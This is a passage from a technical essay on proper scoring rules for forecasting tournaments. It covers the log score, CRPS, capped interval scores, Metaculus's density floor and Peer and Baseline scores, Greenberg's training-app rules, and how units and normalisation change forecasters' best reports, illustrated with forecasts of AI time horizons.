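Suppose the belief is a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the forecaster states a bell curve with the right centre but k times that standard deviation. Under the log score, the stated density gives an expected penalty of ln(kσ√(2π)) + 1/(2k²). Subtracting the honest value, where k is 1, leaves an excess of

ln k + 1/(2k²) − ½.

For k = ½ this is −0.69 + 2 − 0.5 = 0.81, and for k = 2 it is 0.69 + 0.125 − 0.5 = 0.32.

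For CRPS, the second form is easier to use. The difference between a draw from the forecast and the outcome is normal with standard deviation σ√(1 + k²), and the difference between two draws from the forecast is normal with standard deviation kσ√2. The average size of a normal variable centred on zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the expected CRPS is (σ/√π) × [√(2(1 + k²)) − k]. The honest value is σ/√π, or 0.564σ, and the excess is

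(σ/√π) × [√(2(1 + k²)) − k − 1].

This gives 0.046σ for k = ½ and 0.092σ for k = 2.

| Stated width relative to the belief | 90% interval in the running example | Excess log score | Excess CRPS, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single point) | 16 hours exactly | infinite | 0.234 |
| ¼ | 11 to 23 hours | 6.11 | 0.117 |
| ½ | 8 to 32 hours | 0.81 | 0.046 |
| 1 (the belief) | 4 to 64 hours | 0 | 0 |
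| 2 | 1 to 256 hours | 0.32 | 0.092 |
| 4 | 4 minutes to 4,096 hours | 0.92 | 0.469 |

The two columns have different units, so scores can only be compared within a column. The log score penalizes halving the width about two and a half times as much as doubling it, while CRPS penalizes doubling exactly twice as much as halving. CRPS penalizes overconfidence mildly. Halving the width raises the expected penalty by 8%, and giving a single number with no range raises it by 41%.

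To show where the asymmetry comes from, the table lists the penalties that the entrant in the running example would receive for particular outcomes, with CRPS measured in doublings.

| Outcome | Log score: half width | Log score: honest | Log score: double width | CRPS: half width | CRPS: honest | CRPS: double width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
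| 64 hours | 5.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.66 | 1.36 | 1.19 |
| 256 hours | 22.1 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 3.66 | 3.31 | 2.73 |

Under the log score, the penalty for a bell-shaped forecast grows with the square of the outcome's distance from the centre, and it grows fastest for narrow forecasts. Under CRPS, the penalty far from the centre grows linearly with distance, at the same rate for any width. The half-width forecast's CRPS penalty can therefore never exceed the honest forecast's by more than 0.34 doublings, even if the outcome is 10,000 hours.

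Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove that the CRPS result holds for beliefs of any shape. The excess ∫ (F − G)² stays the same if the forecast and the belief trade places. If the forecast starts out matching the belief, doubling the forecast's width therefore gives the same excess as doubling the belief's width. Doubling the belief's width gives the same two curves as halving the forecast's width, but stretched horizontally by a factor of two, so the excess is twice as large. In general, the excess for a forecast k times too wide is k times the excess for one k times too narrow.

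No such general result holds for the log score. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that it penalizes forecasts that are too wide less than forecasts that are too narrow for normal, exponential and several other common families, including log-normal beliefs like the one in the running example. The reverse is true for the inverse gamma family. For the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, the log score penalizes the two errors equally.

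These asymmetries can change a tournament's rankings. Buchweitz and colleagues rescored ten leading teams from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly predictions of deaths. On average, the four teams with the widest forecasts ranked two places higher under the log score than under CRPS, while the four with the narrowest ranked 1.75 places higher under CRPS. The same pattern appeared among the 50 best entries in a retail sales competition.

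Machete's earlier paper, *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011), reaches a different conclusion about CRPS. It agrees that the log score penalizes an error less when it makes the forecast more uncertain, but describes CRPS as penalizing both directions equally. The conclusions differ because the two papers define equal errors differently. Machete adds an error to the true density in one case and subtracts the same error in the other, while Buchweitz and colleagues multiply or divide the width by the same factor. The second comparison is closer to the choice a tournament entrant makes when setting a range.

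### Forecasters who are unsure how uncertain to be

These results imply that an entrant who knows what they believe, but doubts that their report will match it, should lean wide under the log score and narrow under CRPS. Suppose the tournament's drawing tool produces a curve that is either half or twice as wide as intended, with equal chances. The best width to aim for is then 1.46 times the honest width under the log score and 0.68 times under CRPS.

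Doubt about the world has a different effect. Suppose the entrant thinks the right standard deviation is equally likely to be half or twice the original 1.22 doublings. Their belief is then the average of two bell curves, with a 90% interval of about 1.8 to 139 hours, and both rules give the best expected score for reporting that average exactly. If the tournament accepts only a single bell curve, the best one is 1.46 times as wide as the original under the log score and 1.15 times as wide under CRPS. Buchweitz and colleagues likewise find that widening the forecast improves the expected score under both rules for an exponential distribution whose scale might turn out larger or smaller than expected.

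Most doubt about AI progress is of this second kind, since an entrant who can't tell whether growth will speed up is unsure about the world. CRPS gives such an entrant no reason to narrow their range. Its bias towards narrow ranges affects entrants who make reporting mistakes, and the ranking of people whose ranges are the wrong width for any reason.

### The case for each rule

Supporters of the log score like that it is local, meaning it depends only on the forecast's density at the value that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery quote the statistician Bernardo, who argued in 1979 that nothing else should count when judging a scientist's conclusions. Weather researchers have disagreed, because a local rule gives no credit for probability placed near the actual value.

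For example, suppose the outcome is 23 hours, and two entrants each spread half their probability evenly, in doublings, over 16 to 32 hours. The first puts the other half on 8 to 16 hours, and the second puts it on 256 to 512 hours. Both have a log score of 0.69, but their CRPS values are 0.30 and 1.03 doublings. The first forecast would have been much more useful to someone planning safeguards for the end of the year, and only CRPS gives it a better score.

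Opinions also differ on how to score extreme outcomes. The log score is infinite if the forecaster gave the outcome a density of zero. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score when the organiser cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities, because it gives forecasters a reason to think carefully about both. Critics cited by Buchweitz and colleagues reply that people can't judge such small probabilities well and end up choosing arbitrary ones to avoid a disastrous score. CRPS stays finite, so one misguided forecast does less damage to a forecaster's total, but *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) notes that this may seem too lenient in some settings.

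Organizers who want a tournament to reveal how wide people's beliefs are have good reason to prefer the log score, because CRPS penalizes entrants so little for giving no range. But the log score needs many questions. In the running example, the half-width forecast has a penalty of 22 if the horizon reaches 256 hours, while the honest forecast has an average penalty of 1.6, so one such surprise would outweigh a dozen ordinary questions. CRPS scores are also hard to combine across questions, because each is in its question's units. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) warns that questions with large numbers tend to dominate the average.

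### Biases that CRPS can miss

Rongen and colleagues conclude that "CRPS overlooks important biases" and advise against using it to weight experts. They compared five measures of calibration on 6,864 estimates from 49 studies in which experts gave quantiles for quantities with known values. They also simulated experts with known faults. The CRPS measure was the most sensitive of the five to overconfidence, but it failed to detect experts who consistently guessed too high and rewarded experts whose ranges were too wide.

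*Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) introduced a rescaled version of CRPS to compare questions with different units. It replaces the outcome with v, the probability the expert gave to values below it, and scores v against a flat distribution from 0 to 1. The resulting penalty, v² − v + ⅓, is lowest at v = ½ and symmetric around it. An expert whose outcomes all fall at their 40% quantile therefore gets the same score as one whose outcomes fall half at the 40% quantile and half at the 60% quantile, although only the first is biased. An expert with absurdly wide ranges scores best, because every outcome falls near their 50% quantile. Nane and Cooke acknowledge that the rescaled score isn't proper, and they regard underconfidence as relatively rare among experts.

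Ordinary CRPS doesn't have this flaw. With a bell-shaped belief, shifting the forecast by one standard deviation (σ) raises the expected CRPS by 0.27σ, or 48%, which is about six times the increase from halving the width. The finding is still a useful warning to organisers, because converting outcomes to percentiles makes the score improper, even though it looks like a harmless way to put benchmark scores and revenues on the same scale.

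Nane and Cooke also criticise ordinary CRPS for letting forecasters make up for poor calibration with sharpness. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An expert who spreads all probability evenly over 0 to 0.7 has an expected CRPS of 0.197. So does one who spreads it evenly over 0.3 to 0.7, although outcomes fall outside that range 60% of the time, compared with 30% for the first expert's range. The honest forecast, spread evenly over 0 to 1, still does best, at 0.167. Two entrants with equal totals may therefore have very different faults, so an organiser should publish coverage alongside the scores.

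### How Metaculus scores continuous questions

Metaculus uses the log score for numbers and dates, and sets a small minimum density to prevent extreme penalties. If the outcome falls above or below the question's range, Metaculus scores the probability that the forecaster placed on that side of the range, as it would for a yes/no question. It publishes two scores based on the log score, and higher is better for both.

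The Baseline score compares a forecast with a flat distribution over the question's range. Suppose the range is 1 to 256 hours on a log scale, or 8 doublings. The flat distribution then has a density of ⅛ per doubling and a penalty of 2.08 wherever the outcome falls. The entrant in the running example expects a penalty of 1.61, for a gain of 0.47 before Metaculus rescales the result. If the range covered 16 doublings, the same forecast would have an expected gain of 1.16. A high Baseline score can therefore reflect a wide range as well as skill.

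The Peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's on the same question. It is the average log penalty of the other forecasters minus the forecaster's own, again rescaled. Suppose three entrants submit the half-width, honest and double-width curves, and the outcome is 64 hours. Their penalties are 5.8, 2.5 and 2.1, so their Peer scores before rescaling are −3.5, +1.5 and +2.0. The scores on a question add up to zero. Adding the same amount to everyone's penalty doesn't change the scores, which makes hard and easy questions easier to compare.

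In its announcement of the system, Metaculus says that its Peer leaderboard averages scores and is meant to recognise people who research a few questions deeply. The Baseline leaderboard adds scores up, so it favours people who answer many questions.

Subtracting other people's average penalty doesn't change what an entrant should report, as long as the entrant's report can't affect that average. The average depends on the outcome but not on the entrant's report, so the report that minimises the expected log penalty also maximises the expected Peer score. Including the entrant in the average wouldn't change the best report either, because with n entrants it would only multiply the score by (n − 1)/n.

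The condition fails if others can see a forecast and copy it. A well-informed entrant then helps competitors by reporting early and honestly, and may gain by waiting or by posting a misleading forecast. Metaculus hides the combined community forecast at the start of many tournament questions to discourage copying.

Subtraction can also affect whether a forecaster takes part. An honest forecaster always expects a Baseline score of at least zero, because they can't expect their own forecast to score worse than the flat distribution. But someone who thinks the other entrants know more expects a negative Peer score, and would do better to skip the question and get zero.

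Dividing by a reference score is much riskier than subtracting one. Suppose an organiser divides each entrant's Brier score by that of a reference forecast of 90%. The reference forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so the same error counts 81 times as much when the event happens. An entrant who believes the probability is 70% then gets the best expected score by stating 99.5%. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores built on such ratios are generally improper. They add that, for the Brier score, the gain from misreporting fades when the organiser divides totals over many independent questions instead of dividing question by question.

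## Caps on penalties

The interval score and the log score set no limit on the penalty for one very bad forecast, so many organisers add a cap. Depending on how the organiser applies it, the cap may leave an entrant's best answer unchanged or change it a great deal. The change is largest for the entrants who are most unsure.

### Why organisers limit penalties

A single surprise or slip can decide a tournament. The entrant in the running example expects a penalty of 5 per question for honest 90% ranges. Suppose a question asks for minut, but the entrant enters 4 to 64, meaning hours. If the outcome is 16 hours, or 960 minutes, the range misses by 3.9 doublings and the penalty is 82, about as much as for sixteen ordinary questions. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of eleven analyses of forecasting bots, mentions a units bug that cost one bot 80 points on a single question.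 Greenberg points out that when such outliers are possible, it may take many more predictions before an average score reflects skill.

Very large penalties may also drive people away. Greenberg designed his rules for an app that trains beginners, who often predict badly at first, and he wanted them to be able to recover. He also speculated, without giving data, that a few enormous losses would make people too timid. Metaculus had a milder problem with its former Relative score, which compared each forecaster with the community's combined forecast. That forecast is very hard to beat, so most people had negative scores. Many found this demoralising, and it discouraged them from entering tournaments. Metaculus responded by changing the comparison rather than capping the score, so the episode is evidence that unpleasant scores reduce participation, but it doesn't show that caps would help.

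Organisers can't make entrants pay for bad forecasts, so an entrant's prize money can't fall below zero, however large the penalty. This works like a cap on the total penalty.

### Bounded, rescaled and truncated scores

The Brier score has a natural limit of 1, which is the penalty for saying 100% and being wrong. The rule is still proper because the penalty keeps rising with misplaced confidence all the way to 100%. CRPS also has a natural limit when the outcome is bounded. On a benchmark scored from 0 to 100%, it can't exceed 100 percentage points.

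Multiplying a score by a positive constant or adding a constant to it is harmless, but neither limits the effect of outliers. Dividing every interval score by 10 reduces the penalty of 82 to 8.2, but it also reduces the expected penalty of 5 to 0.5, so the slip still counts as much as sixteen ordinary questions. Rescaling mostly makes scores easier to read. Metaculus multiplies its scores by 100 because most people in its survey preferred numbers that go up to 100.

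Capping penalties can give entrants a reason to overstate their confidence. Suppose an organiser uses the log score for a yes/no question but caps the penalty at 4.6, which is the penalty for having given 1% to what happened. An entrant who believes yes is 98% likely expects a penalty of 0.098 for saying 98% and 0.092 for saying 100%. If the answer is no, moving from 98% to 100% raises the penalty from 3.9 to only 4.6, whereas without the cap it would rise to infinity. Anyone who believes an answer is more than about 97.3% likely therefore minimises their expected penalty by stating 100%.

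The organiser could get the same maximum penalty by accepting only probabilities between 1% and 99%. The entrant who believes 98% would then state 98%, and one who believes 99.9% would state 99%, the nearest value allowed. Greenberg's rule for yes/no questions uses this range and rescales the log score so that a forecaster gets zero points for stating 50%, 10 for stating 99% and being right, and about −57 for stating 99% and being wrong.

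The essay *BitBets* bounds the score by offering a limited series of bets. A forecaster who is right gains 1 point on each accepted bet, and one who is wrong loses 1 point on the first, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, 8 on the fourth and so on. Someone who is 89% sure should accept the first four, gaining 4 points if right and losing 15 if wrong. Nobody gains by accepting a bet they consider unfavourable. The drawback is that the bets reveal a forecaster's confidence less precisely. In an earlier tournament that the essay describes, players could choose only four levels of confidence, and anyone whose confidence was between 73.3% and 93.9% did best by stating 80%.

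### What a cap does to the best interval

Suppose the organiser keeps the width term of the interval score but lets the penalty for a miss go no higher than C:

S = (u − l) + min[(2/α) × distance of the miss, C].

The cap takes effect once the outcome lies more than b = αC/2 beyond the nearer end. Raising u by a tiny amount still widens the range by that amount. But it now reduces the miss penalty only if the outcome falls in the band between u and u + b. Further out, the penalty is C either way. The derivative of the expected penalty is therefore

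∂E/∂u = 1 − (2/α) P(u < X < u + b),

and, unless the range collapses to a point, the best upper end satisfies

P(u < X < u + b) = α/2.

Without a cap, the upper end of a 90% interval should have 5% of the probability above it. A cap changes this so that 5% should lie in the band between the upper end and the point where the penalty reaches its cap. Any probability beyond the band is additional, so the upper end moves inwards. The same rule applies to the lower end.

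In the running example, a cap of 10 takes effect half a doubling beyond the range. The entrant's best range is then 5.2 to 50 hours. The entrant puts 5% probability on an outcome between 50 and 70 hours and 4% on a longer one, so the outcome has a 9% chance of falling outside the range on each side and an 82% chance of falling within it. The table gives the best ranges for this entrant and for one with the same median who is twice as unsure.

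| Cap on the miss penalty | Best range, running example | Chance of a hit | Best range, twice as unsure | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 to 64 hours | 90% | 1 to 256 hours | 90% |
| 40 | 4 to 64 hours | 90% | 1.1 to 225 hours | 88% |
| 20 | 4.3 to 60 hours | 88% | 1.7 to 154 hours | 82% |
| 10 | 5.2 to 50 hours | 82% | 3.6 to 72 hours | 63% |
| 6 | 6.7 to 38 hours | 70% | 16 hours exactly | 0% |
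| 4 | 9.2 to 28 hours | 49% | 16 hours exactly | 0% |
| 3 | 16 hours exactly | 0% | 16 hours exactly | 0% |

The interval collapses to a point when the band is too thin to hold 5% of the entrant's probability, even next to the median. This happens at a cap of about 3.06 for the entrant in the running example and about 6.1 for the other entrant. For bell-shaped beliefs, coverage depends only on the cap divided by the standard deviation, so the same cap affects the two entrants differently.

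With a cap of 10, an entrant whose honest range is 4 doublings can lower their expected penalty by reporting 3.3, and one whose honest range is 8 can do so by reporting 4.3. A reader of those reports would hardly notice that the second entrant is twice as unsure as the first. The second entrant also gains much more from misreporting. Their expected penalty falls by about 1.3, from 8.8 to 7.5, while the first entrant's falls by only 0.15, from 4.66 to 4.51.

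A cap of 40 does almost no harm here, but it also gives little protection, since one bad miss still adds as much penalty as eight ordinary questions. A cap tight enough to give meaningful protection will lead forecasters to report narrower ranges.

### The flat fee as a limiting case

Imagine that the organiser keeps the cap at C and makes the multiplier on misses larger and larger. Almost every miss then costs the full C, and the rule turns into the flat fee for a miss. The band beyond each end becomes so thin that its probability is roughly the density at the end times its width, f(u) × αC/2. Setting this equal to α/2 gives

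f(u) = 1/C.

This is the condition for the best range under a flat penalty of C. The α cancels out, so the 90% in the question no longer affects the answer. If the forecaster's belief is skewed, endpoints with equal density leave unequal tails, so the range shifts as well as shrinks.

A tight cap works almost like a flat penalty. If the interval score caps the penalty for a miss at 5, the best interval for the entrant in the running example is 7.5 to 34 hours, which has a 63% chance of containing the outcome. Under a flat penalty of 5, the best interval is slightly wider, at 7 to 37 hours, because a near miss receives the full penalty instead of a smaller one.

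The capped interval score therefore has the same paradox that Casella, Hwang and Robert described for flat penalties, in which the least certain entrants do best to state a single value. An organiser can apply something like their remedy by capping the whole penalty, including the part for width, but this creates a different problem. Suppose the total is capped at 8. The entrant who is twice as unsure has an honest range 8 doublings wide, so an honest report gets the maximum penalty whatever the outcome. That entrant's best report is 4.9 to 52 hours, with an expected penalty of 5.5. The range no longer shrinks to a single value, but it has only a 52% chance of containing the outcome.

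### Limiting the outcome instead of the penalty

A proper alternative is to score extreme outcomes as if they fell at a set limit. The family of interval scores that Greenberg takes from Gneiting and Raftery allows any non-decreasing function as the scale for widths and misses, including one that is flat at both ends. For example, the organiser could treat any value below 1 hour as 1 hour and any value above 256 hours as 256 hours, then apply the ordinary interval score, measured in doublings.

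Suppose the horizon reaches 4,096 hours. The entrant who stated 4 to 64 would normally get a penalty of 4 + 20 × 6 = 124. On the limited scale, the outcome counts as 256 hours, two doublings above the range, so the penalty is 44. The maximum penalty on this scale is 160. Honest reporting remains the best strategy because raising the upper end still reduces the penalty for every outcome above it, an incentive that a cap on the penalty itself would remove.

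The organiser has to fix the limits before anyone answers. If the upper limit is 256 hours, an entrant whose 95% quantile is higher has no reason to reveal how much higher. When AI progress is fast, an upper limit that seemed generous in January may cut off the part of the forecast that people preparing safeguards most want to see. Wider limits give less protection against outliers, but I expect most organisers would prefer that to forecast ranges narrowed by a cap on penalties.

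### The density floor on Metaculus

Metaculus limits the log penalty by adding a flat layer to every forecast density. On a scale where the question's range has length 1, the layer has height 0.01, so it holds 1% of the probability. The density can't fall below 0.01 anywhere in the range, so the log penalty can't exceed 4.6 and the Baseline score can't fall below −230. On yes/no questions, Metaculus instead restricts probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst Baseline score is −897.

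The effect on honesty depends on when the layer is added. If Metaculus added it after the forecaster had chosen a curve, the scored curve would be 99% of the report plus the flat 1%, so a forecaster who wanted the scored curve to match their belief would have to submit a slightly narrower curve. In the running example, with a question range of 1 to 256 hours, the best report would have a 90% interval of about 4.1 to 63 hours instead of 4 to 64. If forecasters submit the finished curve, layer included, they have nothing to compensate for, and the floor only rules out curves that come too close to zero.

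For bots, the second description is correct. According to Metaculus' programming interface documentation, a bot submits 201 cumulative probabilities, and each must exceed the one before by at least 0.00005. Over 200 steps, that adds up to the required 1%. Metaculus' *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting* tells bot makers that they can apply a standardising function to the curve just before submitting it. In a guide to the interface, the code for this function mixes 99% of the bot's curve with 1% of a flat one when both ends of the range are closed. A maker who uses the function without allowing for this will submit a curve very slightly wider than intended, but makers can submit any other valid curve instead.

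Metaculus' FAQ does not specify whether the curve shown to people who draw their forecasts on the website already includes the layer. This matters little in cases like the running example, where the difference is about an hour at the upper end.

Metaculus also caps the probability on any single step at 20%, so a forecaster who is 60% sure of one exact value has to spread that 60% over at least three steps. Bots could once put 59% on a step, while people using the website already faced the 20% limit. On questions with open ends, bots must put at least 0.1% beyond each open end.

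Extreme penalties also depend on the shape of the curve that forecasters can draw. Metaculus' *Numerical question updates* announced a switch from bell curves to logistic curves, which have "slightly less punishing tail behavior". For two curves with the same 90% interval of 4 to 64 hours, an outcome of 1,024 hours gives a log penalty of 13.3 under the bell curve and 8.4 under the logistic, before any floor. The switch changes which beliefs forecasters can easily express, but it doesn't change the scoring rule.

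### Greenberg's rules for calibration training

Greenberg deliberately gave up properness so that interval scores would match what his users expected for hits, misses and outcomes near the middle of a range. He also wanted beginners to be able to interpret a score within seconds, and he wanted ranges too wide to be informative to score about zero. Scores had to have a maximum and a minimum, and change smoothly as the range changed. He had found ways to meet most of these requirements with a proper rule for yes/no questions, but the proper rules he knew for intervals were too restrictive.

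His Distance rule awards points, so here higher is better. Let c be a unit of distance, s the width of the range divided by c, m the distance of a miss divided by c, and M the maximum number of points. Then

points for a hit = 4M × [(x − l)(u − x)/(u − l)²] × 1/(1 + s),

points for a miss = −(2/α) × m − s × m/(1 + m).

For a hit, four times the bracket is 1 in the middle of the range and 0 at either end, and the last factor shrinks as the range widens. For a miss, the first term comes from the interval score. The second term phases in the penalty for width, so that the points start from zero at the edge of the range and don't jump.

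The Order of magnitude rule uses the same formula with logarithms. The width becomes ln(u/l)/c, distances to the outcome become logarithms of ratios, and the middle of the range is the geometric mean of its ends. Greenberg intended this rule for quantities whose rough size people don't know in advance, such as the number of trees in a country, and the Distance rule for things like dates and percentages.

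Users felt that an outcome exactly on the edge of their range should earn something, so he then made the app widen each range a little before scoring it. The Distance rule moves each end outwards by 0.4, and the Order of magnitude rule multiplies the lower end by 0.6 and the upper end by 1.4. He also set the lowest possible score at about −57, the worst possible result on a true/false question. The maximum M is 10, and c is 100 for the Distance rule and ln 100 for the Order of magnitude rule.

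These rules reward ranges that are too wide in some ordinary cases. Suppose an entrant's belief about a benchmark score is a bell curve centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Under the Distance rule, the 90% interval that matches this belief, 34 to 66, earns 5.2 points on average. A range of 25 to 75 earns 5.6, even though it has a 99% chance of containing the outcome. Hits near the ends of a range earn almost nothing. Widening the range moves its ends away from the likely outcomes, and with a unit of 100 the extra width lowers the score only slightly.

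Under the Order of magnitude rule, the entrant in the running example scores best by stating about 4 to 76 hours, which is close to their honest range. This is partly luck, because the app's own widening offsets most of the incentive to widen. The entrant who is twice as unsure scores best by stating about 0.7 to 420 hours instead of their honest range of 1 to 256. The cutoff at −57 barely affects either entrant, because a forecast must miss by about 19 doublings to reach it.

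The case for giving up properness is reasonable for a training app. Users answer many questions, usually with no prize at stake, and few will work out which report maximizes their expected score under such a formula. The app also plots how often their predictions come true, so someone whose 90% ranges contain 99% of outcomes may notice. Even so, a rule that rewards overly wide ranges could teach people to give them. Greenberg tested whether users found the scores intuitive, but he reports no comparison of how well people learned under his rules and under proper ones.

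The defence is much weaker for a prize tournament, where entrants have money to gain and months to study the formula. Greenberg's argument about rapid learning draws on experiments in which animals were rewarded within seconds, so it does not apply to a question that opens in January and resolves in December. His concern that one forecast could dominate the total still applies, but organisers can address it by limiting probabilities or outcomes. They can also make scores easier to understand by scoring forecasts with a proper rule and then converting the results to points against a fixed baseline.

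### Bots that cap their own forecasts

Some developers of forecasting bots cap their bots' predictions, for instance by keeping them between 5% and 95%. Metaculus surveyed 39 developers, including 29 prize winners, after its autumn 2025 bot tournament. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, 38% of the winners capped their predictions, with 47% of the top 15 doing so and 29% of the bottom half. Among winners, capping had a correlation of 0.48 with score (p = 0.005), the strongest of any practice in the survey.

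Capping one's own probabilities makes forecasts less extreme, whereas a cap on the penalty encourages more extreme ones. Capping a bot's probabilities can also be honest, because its maker may not fully trust its output. Suppose a bot outputs 99.9%, but its maker thinks there is a 2% chance that it has misread the question, in which case its answer is no better than a coin toss. The maker's own probability is then 98.9%, and a proper scoring rule rewards reporting that number. Metaculus suggests a similar explanation: one misreading or outdated news story at very high confidence can wipe out a season's gains, while the reward for being extremely confident and right is small.

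However, the evidence that capping helps is weak. The percentages correspond to 7 of the top 15 winners and 4 of the other 14, and the survey covered many other practices that might have stood out by chance. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* repeated the exercise for the spring 2026 tournament and found no relationship between capping and score (correlation −0.03 among 41 bots, p = 0.85). The methods differ, since the first analysis compares winners with each other and the second covers all surveyed bots with at least 100 scored questions. Better models may also have made fewer of the blunders that caps protect against. In the spring data, bots whose makers used code to push forecasts towards 0% or 100% tended to score lower (correlation −0.30), but this was not significant after Metaculus corrected for testing 33 traits.

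Bot makers disagree about whether to cap predictions. In Metaculus' *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers*, one wrote that many bots would benefit from capping their predictions. Another had allowed forecasts as extreme as 0.1% and 99.9% and thought this had made little difference, but had not yet checked whether it did any harm.

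## Units, log scales and normalisation

An organiser can score forecasts of time horizons in hours, in doublings or on some other scale. In the running example, the honest 90% interval is 4 to 64 hours whichever scale is used. But the scale determines how heavily each mistake counts, and so which questions and which end of each range deserve most of an entrant's time.

### Hours or doublings

Switching from hours to doublings changes the penalties greatly, but an honest entrant still reports the same interval, because an increasing scale keeps the outcomes in the same order. An entrant who sees a 5% chance of more than 64 hours also sees a 5% chance of more than 6 on the doublings scale. Brehmer and Gneiting even allow a different increasing scale at each end of the interval.

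| Outcome | Miss penalty, in hours | Total, in hours | Miss penalty, in doublings | Total, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60 | 120 | 40 | 44 |
| 2 hours | 40 | 100 | 20 | 24 |
| 4 to 64 hours | 0 | 60 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 hours | 1,280 | 1,340 | 20 | 24 |
| 256 hours | 3,840 | 3,900 | 40 | 44 |

If a forecast range is 4 to 64 hours, outcomes of 2 and 128 hours both miss it by one doubling, but a penalty proportional to the miss in hours is 32 times as large for the outcome of 128.

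An entrant scored in hours should therefore put nearly all their effort into the upper end. The honest range has an expected penalty of about 94. Lowering the upper end from 64 to 32 adds 36 to that, while raising the lower end from 4 to 8 adds only 6. Stating 0 to 64 adds about 3. When the range is scored in doublings, halving the upper end or doubling the lower end adds 1.3 to an expected penalty of 5, and a lower end of zero makes the range infinitely wide. The forum post *A Proper Scoring Rule for Confidence Intervals* recommends log units to keep the lower bound important.

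Organisers who want more effort at the upper end can still score in doublings and give the upper quantile's loss more weight.

Units also determine how much each question counts in the total. If a second question is about a weaker system, with a median of 16 minutes and the same uncertainty in doublings, its expected penalty is 1.6 when scored in hours, so the first question counts 60 times as much. For revenue, switching from billions of dollars to millions multiplies every penalty by a thousand. Surprising outcomes also count for more on a raw scale. If the horizon reaches 256 hours, the penalty equals that of about forty ordinary questions of the same kind when scored in hours, compared with nine when scored in doublings.

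The log score avoids the problem because a change of scale leaves the differences between forecasters' scores unchanged, as Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*. For example, if the outcome is 16 hours, switching from density per doubling to density per hour adds 2.4 to every forecaster's penalty. The choice of scale does matter for the interval score, quantile loss and CRPS.

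### Percentages with a ceiling

Doublings are a good unit for a quantity that can keep growing, but a benchmark score can't exceed 100%. If an entrant's honest range is 90% to 99% and misses are measured in percentage points, the outcome can exceed the upper end by at most one point. An outcome of 99.9% brings a penalty of 18, while an outcome of 80% brings a penalty of 200, so the entrant has little reason to think hard about the upper end.

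Measuring in doublings of the percentage would make this worse, because the step from 50% to 100% is only one doubling. An alternative is to use the odds of solving a problem, which are the share solved divided by the share unsolved. A score of 90% has odds of 9, and 99% has odds of 99. When scores are measured in doublings of the odds, the penalty is 67 for the miss at 99.9% and 23 for the miss at 80%.

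The better scale depends on what the score means. Going from 99% to 99.9% cuts failures tenfold, which matters a great deal if people will use the system without checking its work. On a 50-problem benchmark, though, 98% and 100% differ by one problem, and the odds scale would make the result depend heavily on it. A perfect score also has infinite odds, so the organiser needs to fix a correction in advance, such as adding half a problem to both the solved and unsolved counts.

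### When scaling changes the best answer

Dividing a penalty by a number fixed before the outcome is known keeps a proper rule proper, but dividing by something that depends on the outcome generally doesn't. Bosse and colleagues give a similar condition for changing the scale: the transformation must not depend on the forecasts or on anything still unknown when people forecast. This condition allows dividing by last year's value but not by next year's.

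To see what goes wrong, let g be the density the forecaster believes, and suppose the organiser multiplies a proper penalty S(F, x) by a weight w(x) that depends on the outcome x. The expected penalty is

∫ w(x) S(F, x) g(x) dx = W ∫ S(F, x) g*(x) dx,

where W = ∫ w(x) g(x) dx and g*(x) = w(x) g(x)/W. Apart from the constant W, this is the expected penalty of someone who believes g*. Because S is proper, the best report is g*, the belief multiplied by the weight and rescaled to a total probability of 1. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, proves the matching result for quantiles, so the best interval runs between the 5% and 95% quantiles of g*.

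If the organiser divides the interval score by the outcome in hours to try to turn it into a relative error, the weight is 1/x, so g* gives more probability to short horizons. For a belief that is a bell curve in doublings, g* has the same shape, but its median is lower by a factor of exp(s²), where s is the standard deviation in natural logarithms. In the running example, s is 1.216 × 0.693 = 0.843, so the factor is 2.03. The median falls from 16 to 7.9 hours, and the best 90% interval becomes about 2 to 31 hours instead of 4 to 64.

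The entrant gives that interval a 78% chance of containing the outcome and sees a 21% chance of a horizon above its upper end. Misreporting in this way lowers the expected scaled penalty by about a third, from 6.1 to 4.1. For an entrant with the same true median who is twice as unsure, the reported median falls by a factor of 17. The "90% interval" that minimises that entrant's expected penalty runs from about 3.5 minutes to 15 hours, entirely below their true median.

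The same formula applies when the organiser divides Brier scores by those of a 90% reference forecast. The division effectively multiplies a forecaster's odds of a yes by 81, so someone who believes 70% gets the best expected score by stating 99.5%.

Percentage error has the same defect, yet 44% to 52% of respondents used it in three of the four business surveys that Gneiting collected. He also simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset's value. A "statistician" knew the true process and forecast its mean, while a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The pessimist's average percentage error was about one-eighteenth of the statistician's. Dividing by the forecast instead of the outcome favours high forecasts, and under that rule an "optimist" who always forecast 5 scored better than both. In the running example, the best single guess is 7.9 hours if the error is divided by the outcome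 and 33 hours if it is divided by the guess.

Very small outcomes inflate percentage errors. In Nane and Cooke's data on expert judgment, the largest average percentage error exceeded one million.

The order of taking logs and scoring also matters. Bosse and colleagues simulated a forecaster whose correct standard deviation on the log scale was 1. When they took logs of the forecast and the outcome and then computed CRPS, stating 1 gave the best average score. When they computed CRPS first and then took the log of the score, stating 0.9 was best, which is too narrow.

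### The forecaster's dilemma

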